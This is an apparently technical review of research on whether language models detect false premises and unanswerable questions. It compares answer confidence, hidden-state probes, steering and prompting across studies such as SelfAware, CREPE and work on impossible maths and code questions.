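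The tests used ordinary trivia and factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When an added instruction allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of semantic illusions barely changed, as expected from the definition, under which one correct answer outweighs any number of uncertain ones.

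The distinction is useful in practice. Without that instruction, seven uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. The labels stabilised after about ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues also found that signals from hidden states detected confabulations better than other uncertainty signals did. This fits Tan and colleagues' earlier finding that probes work best on consistent errors.

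A semantic illusion is only modest evidence that the model knows the fact, however. The median rate of correct answers across 30 rewordings was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Even a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts about 79% of the time:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

How the Great Wall error is classified depends largely on which rewordings count as equivalent. "What makes the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" keeps the false premise, while "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" removes it. A model might explain the myth whenever it is asked "why" or "what makes", yet answer "no" to the direct question. Under a strict reading of Kim and colleagues' test, that error would be a confabulation, which they suggest comes from missing or inaccessible knowledge. The "no" would show that the model had the correct answer.

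## Whether confidence reveals a false premise

A model might accept a false premise, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but be less confident than usual in its answer. If so, software could flag the answer without needing any facts about the Wall. Wagner tested this on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary answer confidence was almost useless for detecting false premises, while hidden states were moderately useful.

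### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner first divided questions into three classes: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and questions with no proper answer as asked. Confidence scores usually have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Wagner asked whether they also pick out the unanswerable questions.

The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). The researchers gathered 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), the answerable questions came from two reading-comprehension datasets and one trivia dataset. The same paper lists reasons the others are unanswerable,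 including a lack of scientific consensus, speculation about the future, subjectivity and too many variables. False premises are not on that list, so SelfAware covers other kinds of unanswerable question.

For each model, Wagner drew 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for Qwen2.5 3B) and asked the model to answer each in a few words. Wagner used the mean token log-probability and the first-token entropy as measures of confidence in the answer, and also recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

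A trained probe would have an unfair advantage over a raw confidence score, so Wagner trained the same kind of simple classifier on the confidence score as on the probe's inputs. The table gives AUROC on questions held back from training.

| Classifier reads | Classifier predicts | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | Correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
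| Answer confidence | Answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state | Correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state | Answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Answer confidence was fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the five models, but poor at detecting unanswerable questions in all five. For Gemma and Qwen2.5 14B, the margin of error on the score for detecting unanswerable questions includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The models' hidden states distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones almost perfectly.

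### The L-shaped pattern

Plotting answer confidence on the horizontal axis and the hidden-state answerability score on the vertical axis shows how the two differ. These are Gemma's averages, in standardised units:

| Class | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable question | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Correct answers had high confidence and high answerability scores, wrong answers had low confidence but high answerability scores, and unanswerable questions were low on both. The other models showed the same pattern. In three of the five models, average confidence was slightly higher on unanswerable questions than on wrong answers, although the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen2.5 3B.

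This pattern is less damaging to answer confidence than the AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 suggests. Low confidence still warns that something is wrong, but it cannot show whether the fault lies in the answer or in the question. The AUROC is low partly because the answerable group contains so many wrong answers. If a is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, then:

AUROC(answerable vs unanswerable) = a × AUROC(correct vs unanswerable) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong vs unanswerable)

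Gemma got 28% of the answerable questions right. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose its confidence ranked correct answers above unanswerable questions 80% of the time, and wrong answers above them 47% of the time. The overall AUROC would be 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.47, or about 0.56, which matches Gemma's score. With the same two invented figures, a model that got 90% of the answerable questions right would score about 0.77.

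The results fit this explanation, though five models are too few to confirm it. Accuracy rose from 28% for Gemma to 42% for Llama, and the AUROC for answerability rose from 0.56 to 0.67. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception, with 37% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.54. However, its confidence was also the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. A much more accurate model might therefore score higher on SelfAware without any new signal in its confidence.

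Using both scores can help a system decide when to answer. Wagner set limits on how often a model could answer unanswerable questions (15%) and give wrong answers to answerable ones (50%). In the final test of Llama, a rule based on confidence alone kept 5 of 16 correct answers, a rule that required both scores to be high kept 12, and a classifier that combined the scores kept 13. With only 16 correct answers in the test, the one-answer difference between the last two means little.

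### How much of the signal is wording

Hidden states may have done so well on SelfAware because its answerable and unanswerable questions look different. The answerable ones come from question-answering datasets and the unanswerable ones from discussion sites, where people are more likely to ask what the future holds or what makes a good life. Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a question but not their order, and it detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the separation.

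The answerability classifier's training labels put correct and wrong answers in one group, which might have caused it to score them alike. To control for this, Wagner retrained it on only correct answers and unanswerable questions. It still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, and separated correct from wrong answers much less well (0.60 to 0.70).

This rules out the labels as the cause, but not the wording of the questions. The correct and wrong answers are to questions from the same datasets, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise trivia questions would also group them together.

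Some models could also identify answerable questions when asked. Wagner estimated P(IK) by asking each model whether it could correctly answer the question and taking the probability of "yes". P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. The AUROC of P(True), which is measured by asking the model whether the answer it has just given is true, ranged from 0.62 to 0.78.

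Gemma's good result seems to come from P(IK) separating the kinds of question that have an answer from those that don't, rather than from an accurate estimate of what Gemma knew. P(IK) averaged 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones, but Gemma got only 28% of the answerable questions right, so P(IK) greatly overestimated how many it could answer.

### Real questions with false premises

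A cleaner test needs sound and faulty questions from the same source. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions for *CREPE* from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment exposed a false presupposition. A third annotator settled disagreements. In the test set, 751 of 3,004 questions (25%) had a false presupposition.

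Yu and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 questions with false premises by type. The most common type, at 30%, wrongly describes what something does. "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" is an example, because power grids balance supply and demand from moment to moment and the plants don't store current. "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" is closest to this type. Another 22% assumed a false property, as when someone asks how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands, although the blocks are weaker than they look. A further 22% assumed a false connection between facts, and 14% stated the falsehood in a separate clause.

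Wagner repeated the measurements on 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without. This time Wagner added a direct premise check, asking the models whether each question rested on a false or mistaken premise. The table gives the AUROC for detecting false premises.

| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, untrained | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
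| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Direct premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, trained classifier | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Hidden state, mean difference | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
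| Hidden state, classifier trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones, so their confidence in their answers was almost useless for detecting false premises. For every model, a classifier given only the words of the question did better.

Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped a little, but most of them still classified most questions as sound. Qwen2.5 7B's average probability that a question was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise. P(IK) is also an ambiguous measure here, because a model that could correct the premise might reasonably assign a high probability to answering the question correctly.

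Hidden states gave the best results, especially with the mean-difference method. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this method to predict correct answers, and Wagner applied it to false and sound premises. The method probably beat the trained classifier because it is simpler. A classifier with thousands of weights can easily learn accidental patterns from a few hundred examples.

The signal is much weaker than it appeared from the SelfAware figures. If the scores for both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 can classify about 71% of a balanced set correctly, and one with an AUROC of 0.69 about 64%. Wagner also chose thresholds meant to let a model answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, the models would have answered 7% to 9% of those with false premises, but only 9% to 27% of the sound ones. For Qwen2.5 3B, both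 rates were about 9%, so the threshold worked no better than refusing questions at random.

### How fair the comparison is

The hidden-state methods had an advantage over the direct premise check because they learned from labelled CREPE questions, while the model received no examples. The classifier in the last row of the table didn't have this advantage, since it learned only from SelfAware. It scored 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for each model's best result when asked directly, although asking worked slightly better for Gemma. This comparison may understate what the hidden states contain, because SelfAware's questions are faulty for different reasons than CREPE's.

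The transfer supports the idea that the two kinds of question share something inside the models, because Reddit users asking about cement blocks and Quora users asking about the future share little vocabulary. But a bag-of-words classifier is a weak test of how much wording reveals, since it ignores word order. A better text classifier might find more clues in the questions themselves.

Mistakes in the labels would lower every score. If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.90. Yu and colleagues found that one question in their sample of 50 had no false presupposition, but this check could not show how many false presuppositions the annotators had missed in other questions. They also say that people can reasonably disagree about what a question takes for granted.

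A model may also fail to detect a false premise because it lacks the relevant fact. Wagner did not check whether each model had the correct facts about power plants or cement blocks, and models this small often would not have. The CREPE scores therefore mix questions where the model had the relevant fact with questions where it did not. Most models probably have the correct fact about the Great Wall because the myth is so widely discussed, which could make the signal stronger. But the signal could also be weaker if the myth resembles ordinary recall, as Cheang and colleagues' results suggest.

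The way Wagner measured confidence may also matter. CREPE questions call for an explanation of a paragraph or more, but Wagner asked for a few words and stopped the model after 24 tokens. Confidence in a full explanation could behave differently. By the formula for mixed groups, if the models gave poor, hesitant answers to many of the sound questions, those answers would hide any loss of confidence on the false-premise ones. CREPE has no simple way to grade long answers, so Wagner could not separate the poor answers from the good ones.

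### Why confidence drops for invented countries

In one of Wagner's tests, Gemma answered ordinary factual questions about real, prominent countries and about countries with made-up names. Its answer confidence distinguished the two kinds of question well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The earlier account of recall can explain this. A made-up country name has no learned link to any capital, so the probability stays spread over many candidates whether or not the model detects that the country is invented. Wagner's explanation is that Gemma recognises the names as fictional, which is also possible, given that Ferrando and colleagues found features for unknown names in the same model.

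The question "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" has a false premise, but a model would still concentrate its probability on a few words, because it has strong associations with the Wall and can cite its length as the explanation. If asked about the invented Quellmar Gate, the model might be less confident about the architect's name but could still be confident about other details, such as the dynasty.

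Wagner used the invented countries for another check on whether the classifiers were just picking up on wording. A classifier trained on SelfAware separated made-up from real countries with an AUROC of 0.76, and one trained on the countries scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The two sets share little vocabulary, so particular words can't account for all of the signal. Wagner ran this check only on Gemma.

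However, models are not always less confident when they lack knowledge. In another experiment, Wagner compared well-known countries with real but less prominent ones, such as Nauru and Comoros. Uncertainty in the output detected the less prominent countries with an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.55 across capitals, languages and currencies, while internal signals scored 0.80 to 1.00. These figures may understate how useful confidence is, because Wagner chose the less prominent countries from lists made in advance and counted any answer about them as an error, even a correct one. If a model knew the capital of Comoros and gave it confidently, that answer counted against the confidence score.

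### Questions about a passage

In most earlier research on answerability, the model reads a passage, and a question is unanswerable if the passage does not contain the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets of this kind. They trained a probe on the last-layer hidden state of the reply's first token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset.

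They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 for Flan-UL2, the middle-sized model. The hint was an instruction telling the model what to reply if the question had no answer.

| Dataset | Replies, ordinary prompt | Replies, prompt with a hint | Probe, ordinary prompt |
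|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions written about a paragraph | 46.3% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Natural Questions, searches typed into Google | 13.8% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSiQue, questions that combine several facts | 6.8% | 67.3% | 78.3% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model gave answers to most of the unanswerable questions, even though a probe could identify them from its hidden states. The probe's F1 ranged from 75.5% to 90.4% across three models. A probe on the first layer, where hidden states encode little more than the token's identity, scored below 50% in every case.

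The hint removed most of the gap, and on SQuAD the replies became slightly more accurate than the probe. Much of the original failure evidently occurred because the model did not treat "unanswerable" as an acceptable reply. But the hint also lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by about 8 percentage points on average.

Slobodkin and colleagues also looked at replies that the model gave a high probability but did not return. Beam search keeps several of the most probable replies as the model writes, then returns the highest-scoring one. When they counted a question as identified as unanswerable if any of three such replies said it was, Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD rose from 50.1% to 65.4%.

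Researchers tested whether the model uses information about a question's answerability by erasing it. They changed the hidden state of the first reply token as little as possible while making it impossible for any linear classifier to recover answerability. The model then recognised fewer unanswerable questions, with F1 falling from 50.1% to 31.2%. Exact answers to answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some general damage too.

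In these tests, the passage in the prompt doesn't contain the answer to the question. A model can detect this by comparing the question with the passage, without recalling anything from training. To detect that a question falsely assumes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the model has to recall a fact from training, so a signal that works for passages might fail for false premises.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested exactly this. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and began with questions about passages:

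1. At each layer, and at each of the formatting tokens after the question, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Each subtraction gave a candidate direction.
2. They added each candidate to the model's hidden states and measured how much more likely the model became to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".
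3. They kept the direction with the largest effect and scored new questions by how far their hidden states lay along it.

Strengthening the chosen direction made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Reversing it cut these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore strongly influences whether a model declines. Since Lavi and colleagues selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable", it may partly represent a readiness to decline, not just a judgment about the question.

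They then applied directions learned from passages to SelfAware and CREPE, adjusting only the threshold. F1 was 71.3% to 78.7% on SelfAware and 59.1% to 61.9% on CREPE. If these are averages over both classes, as in their main tests, random guessing would score 50% or slightly less, so the CREPE scores show only a weak signal for false premises.

Their CREPE result is close to Wagner's, although the numbers look different. If we again assume normal distributions, the AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 for Wagner's transferred classifier corresponds to judging about 61% to 64% of a balanced set correctly. Both results are modest, and they came from two groups of models, with directions learned from two unrelated kinds of question.

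### Signals that predict errors on sound questions

Some research on whether a model can answer a question uses "answerable" in another sense. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) calls a question non-answerable if the model answers it incorrectly, so even a trivia question with a correct answer can be non-answerable. The paper's tests used trivia, science and maths questions, none chosen for having a false premise, so they measured the difference between Wagner's correct and wrong classes.

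Their method, Internal Confidence, asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately and takes the probability of "yes" against "no". It then calculates the same probability from hidden states at earlier layers and tokens, as if each were the final one, and averages them:

Internal Confidence = Σ w × P(Yes)

The last token at the last layer receives about half of the total weight, and the weights w fall off quickly with distance from it. The method needs no training and no written answer.

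The average AUROC was 0.598 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.642 for Llama 8B and 0.671 for Qwen 14B. Using only the last token at the last layer gave 0.598, 0.555 and 0.609, so including earlier layers and tokens raised the AUROC in the two larger models. The method's main benefit is speed. On maths questions with Qwen, it took 0.3 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.668, while computing the probability of the full answer took 25 seconds and reached 0.685.

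These scores are of little help in detecting false premises. A high score would suggest that the model assigns a high probability to answering the question well, and Wagner's P(IK) results on CREPE show that this probability depends only weakly on whether the premise is true.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, examined whether uncertainty and error are the same thing inside a model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice exam questions and measured the entropy over the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

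They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were more active in one group of answers than in another. They compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones to find features related to uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident correct ones to find features related to error. In Llama, 700 features were linked to uncertainty alone, 255 to error alone and 102 to both.

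Switching the features off had different effects:

- Suppressing a feature linked to uncertainty alone could do serious harm. The worst case lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 percentage points.
- Suppressing a feature linked to error alone usually did nothing, with an average change in accuracy of −0.03 points.
- Suppressing 55 of the features linked to both raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205.

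The last result matters most to anyone who relies on confidence. Patel and colleagues had chosen those 55 features because suppressing each one reduced entropy without hurting accuracy, so some drop in entropy was expected. But entropy fell very far while accuracy rose by only one point. The altered model was far more certain and still got 37% of the questions wrong. If the entropy is in nats, 0.2 roughly corresponds to giving one option a probability of 95%.

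Before any features were suppressed, entropy predicted errors well, with an AUROC of 0.805. Three of the features linked to both uncertainty and error reached 0.787 by themselves, so looking inside the model gave no advantage over its output on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Hidden states did better than answer confidence on CREPE because it involved a different task, detecting a fault in the question.

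The results for features linked only to error are less reliable than the others. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, 7.5% of those features in Llama kept their classification. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have qualified by chance.

### Why uncertainty could predict errors in Llama 2

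Yuan and colleagues reported that a model's uncertainty is strongly associated with bad replies to false-premise questions, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Wagner found that confidence hardly differs between false-premise questions and sound ones. Both findings can be true because the first is about the quality of the reply and the second is about the type of question.

Yuan and colleagues tested only questions with false premises and used uncertainty to predict which ones would fool the model. Wagner mixed false-premise questions with sound ones and used confidence to predict which had false premises.

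Confidence can separate good from bad replies to false-premise questions without separating those questions from sound ones. In an invented example, a model answers ten sound questions, five correctly with a confidence of 0.9 and five wrongly with a confidence of 0.6. It also answers ten false-premise questions, correcting the premise in five with a confidence of 0.9 and accepting it in five with a confidence of 0.6. Among the false-premise questions, confidence perfectly separates corrections from acceptances, so the AUROC is 1.0. But both sets of ten have the same confidence scores, so the AUROC for telling false-premise questions from sound ones is 0.5, no better than chance.

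The conflict is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures, because the score of 0.91 came from the measure that requires the correct answers. Ordinary confidence was a weak predictor even of which false premises would fool the model.

The studies also used different kinds of falsehoods. Yuan and colleagues altered dates and prizes that the model had already recalled correctly, so the true detail could compete with the false one and lower confidence. A small model may not have learned the facts that would compete with CREPE's misconceptions about steam or electricity. The Great Wall myth could lower confidence or leave it unchanged, since training text contains both the claim and its correction. If the two compete as the model begins its reply, its confidence might drop. But if the question's wording has already led the model to favor the myth, it could give the usual false explanation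 as confidently as it says that the Wall is in China.

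## Why a model may answer a question it registers as faulty

A model may explain why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon because its hidden states contain no sign that the question is faulty, or because they contain a sign that has too little effect on the reply. Researchers call the second case a routing failure, because the information exists in one part of the computation but does not reach the part that would use it.

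A model with no internal signal that a question is faulty has to learn the relevant fact or get better at retrieving it. If the model has the signal but answers anyway, developers could train it to act on the signal, or software could detect the signal with a probe and intervene.

A successful probe counts against the first explanation, but only changing the signal can show how much it affects the reply. Both explanations can be partly right. Hidden states detected the false premises in CREPE only moderately well, so a model that always acted on that signal would still make many mistakes.

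### Impossible maths and code questions

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Another asks what the Python expression (1).startswith("1") returns, but it raises an error because numbers have no such method. Models sometimes answered "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

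Du and Hu built 800 pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs of code questions. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer, as with 84 ÷ 4 and 84 ÷ 0. Question length predicted which ones had answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). The comparison is therefore much better controlled than in SelfAware, where vocabulary alone largely predicted whether a question had an answer.

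They looked for a signal in the hidden state before the model wrote anything:

1. They found the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable questions varied most. These mainly reflect things like topic and phrasing.
2. They removed those directions from the hidden state of every question x, which left a remainder, R(x).
3. They subtracted the average remainder for answerable questions from the average for impossible ones. This gave a direction, d.
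4. They scored new questions by how closely their remainders pointed along it:

score(x) = cos(R(x), d)

Across 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.939, and the lowest score for any model and subject was 0.841. Skipping the removal step gave 0.907, so the result does not depend much on that step.

The signal was much weaker for some kinds of question. Du and Hu report scores for each kind from an earlier group of eight models. Division by zero scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but matrices with no inverse scored between 0.55 and 0.96, perhaps because a model has to do a calculation to spot the problem. The two examples above also come from harder kinds, undefined trigonometric values (0.67 to 0.87) and Python errors of the startswith kind (0.63 to 0.89). Models may therefore have answered some of these questions wrongly simply because they did not register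 the fault.

### Why the signal does not trigger a refusal

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Du and Hu asked whether models use the same mechanism for impossible questions. If they did, the refusal direction and the direction for impossible questions should be nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The average was 0.087, so the two directions are almost unrelated.

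Training models to refuse harmful requests would therefore probably not make them better at rejecting impossible questions. This training also does not seem to be what separated the two directions. In six comparisons between a chat model and a base model (a version without that training), the similarity between the directions was low in both. The base models already detected impossible maths questions with an average AUROC of 0.977.

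The low similarity is weaker evidence about why models give wrong answers, because harmful requests and impossible sums have little in common, and "that is undefined" is a correction rather than a refusal. Du and Hu checked replies to impossible questions for explicit refusals such as "I cannot answer" and found none. The four models they studied most closely still pointed out the fault in 184 of 386 replies (48%), so these models evidently have some other way to reject a faulty question.

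To study that other route, Du and Hu compared the hidden states for impossible questions that a model rejected with those for impossible questions it answered. The direction between these two groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the impossibility direction, ranging from 0.16 to 0.59. The positive value means that the signal tended to be stronger for the questions the model rejected, so some of the wrong answers probably came from a weak signal.

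### Changing the signal to change the reply

Du and Hu then steered each of the four models while it generated answers. They added the impossibility direction to the hidden states for valid questions, to see whether the model would start calling those questions invalid. They subtracted it for impossible questions the model had rejected, to see whether it would start answering them. As a control, they repeated both tests with a random direction.

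The table shows, in percentage points, how many more replies changed with the impossibility direction than with the random one. Each figure is for the steering strength that worked best.

| Model | Maths: valid question rejected | Maths: impossible question answered | Code: valid question rejected | Code: impossible question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
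| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

The range of 33 to 52 points that Du and Hu highlight covers the ten results above 30. Only Mistral exceeded 30 points in all four tests. The groups were small, and the 52-point effect corresponds to 12 of 23 replies. Language models did much of the labelling, and a researcher reviewed only the uncertain cases. Many of the weaker results came from models whose text became repetitive or nonsensical under strong steering.

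These results are still good evidence that the signal influences replies. Subtracting it made models answer questions they had previously rejected, so it had probably helped them reject those questions.

These two tests do not show that a stronger signal would fix the wrong answers, because neither started with an impossible question that the model had answered. A broader but cruder test on 16 models included such questions. Adding the direction reduced wrong answers by an average of 13 percentage points on impossible maths questions and 9 on impossible code questions. Even these gains may be too high, because Du and Hu picked the best steering strength for each model and did not subtract the effect of a random direction. If a routing failure were the whole explanation, the improvement should be larger.

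### Why the result may not extend to false premises

Du and Hu warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one kind. They distinguish formal impossibilities, questions whose answer is missing from a given passage, and questions with a false premise, and they limit their main conclusions to the first kind. Steering had a much smaller effect on questions about a passage. It raised the share of answerable questions that models rejected by 4 to 24 percentage points more than a random direction did. The models had rejected too few unanswerable questions to test whether steering could also make them accept questions they had rejected.

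Du and Hu tested detection of false premises, but not steering. They used FalseQA, a set of 687 questions with false premises and 687 without. Directions learned from impossible maths questions detected the false premises with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.90, depending on which of eight older models they used. The highest scores suggest that the two kinds of fault share a strong signal, but at the lowest scores the direction is barely useful. Some false-premise questions are also debatable. Du and Hu give the example "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?", although carbon dioxide does contain oxygen.

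There is good reason to expect a difference, because one rule covers every division by zero, while correcting the Great Wall question requires a particular fact. A model could therefore handle every division by zero correctly and still repeat the myth.

Comparing a probe with a model's replies can be misleading, as an informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows. On SelfAware, a probe identified unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of them. This gap may not be a routing failure, because the model also declined 27.4% of the answerable questions (641 of 2,337). Its decision to decline therefore had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. It may have been declining because it did not know the answer, which is reasonable for trivia.

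The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions ask for opinions or predictions, and a thoughtful discussion can be a better reply than "I don't know". A small language model classified each reply as declining or answering, and the experimenters checked only 15 of its decisions by hand. The vocabulary of the questions also inflates the probe's score.

### When a model takes back its own answer

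Research on retraction found a signal that strongly affects what a model writes but is often wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and immediately says so, without anyone asking it to check. They set up the test in three steps:

1. They asked a model questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected its wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton.
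2. In a separate conversation, they asked where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it, which showed that the model had the relevant fact.
3. They placed the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of these wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5 7B 11%. On a second set of questions, which asked for a child of a named parent, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively.

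Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers from three other sets of questions to see what the models registered as they wrote. They describe the probe as measuring a model's momentary belief in its answer. It predicted whether a model would take an answer back better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. For example, a model could give Clinton's real birthplace when asked for it, yet have hidden states that resembled those for a correct answer just after naming her as someone born in New York.

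In tests on Llama, three ordinary uncertainty measures, based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples, predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533.

Steering confirmed that the signal affects the reply. When Yang and Jia shifted the hidden state of the answer's last token towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70% of all answers. When they shifted it towards "correct", the models took back almost none. The steering did not improve the models' judgment, because it affected right and wrong answers alike. In one version of the test, Llama took back 97% of its wrong answers, but only half of its retractions were justified. Half of the answers were wrong to begin with, so taking back every answer would have produced the same share of justified retractions.

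Whether a model retracts a wrong answer depends partly on whether it keeps writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after its answer 74% of the time, before it could retract anything. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue. On the birthplace questions, this alone raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%, and 83% of its retractions were justified. Asking for a very short reply could therefore prevent a correction that the model would otherwise make.

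The steering also changed the information that later tokens receive from the answer through attention. Yang and Jia copied either the attention weights or the lists of numbers those weights multiply from a steered run into an ordinary one. With "is" added, copying the weights raised the retraction rate for wrong birthplace answers from 57% to 59%, while copying the lists raised it to 98%. The signal therefore works mainly by changing the information stored at the answer, and much less by changing how closely the model attends to it.

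Fine-tuning produced a more useful improvement. After training on examples of right and wrong answers, Llama retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers, and 78% of its retractions were justified. The original probe also became better at predicting which answers were correct. Training had evidently made the internal signal more accurate, which in turn improved the replies.

These findings suggest how a model could have the right fact about the Great Wall and still lack a useful signal that the "why" question is faulty. It might process that question as though the Wall were visible, so there would be no warning to influence the reply. This is an inference, because Yang and Jia studied claims that the model had made itself, and a model may treat a user's assumption differently. Applying the same kind of probe to the word "Moon" in both the direct question and the "why" question would test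 this inference.

### Telling a model to check the premise

If a model has a usable signal that a question is faulty and fails to act on it only because the prompt doesn't call for a correction, an instruction might be enough to change its response. Wagner tested this with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer in a few words. The second prompt also told the model to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering.

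Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly contested a premise under the ordinary prompt. This result exaggerates the problem because the software cut replies off after 24 tokens and Wagner counted only replies that used certain phrases to deny the premise. With the added instruction and a limit of 48 tokens, Llama contested 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. It objected to one sound premise by saying "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although Neosporin is an antibiotic ointment.

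Wagner then gave the added instruction only to the 35% of questions that a probe scored as most faulty, based on the model's hidden state. The probe was trained on other CREPE questions. For comparison, Wagner also gave the instruction to a random 35%.

| Who gets the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, false premises contested | Llama 3.1 8B, sound premises contested | Qwen2.5 7B, false premises contested | Qwen2.5 7B, sound premises contested |
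|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner concludes that the instruction makes models more willing to object but doesn't help them tell which premises are false. This fits Qwen, which contested sound premises slightly more often than false ones. But it understates Llama's ability to tell them apart a little. With 120 questions in each group, Llama's difference of 17 percentage points is larger than chance would usually produce.

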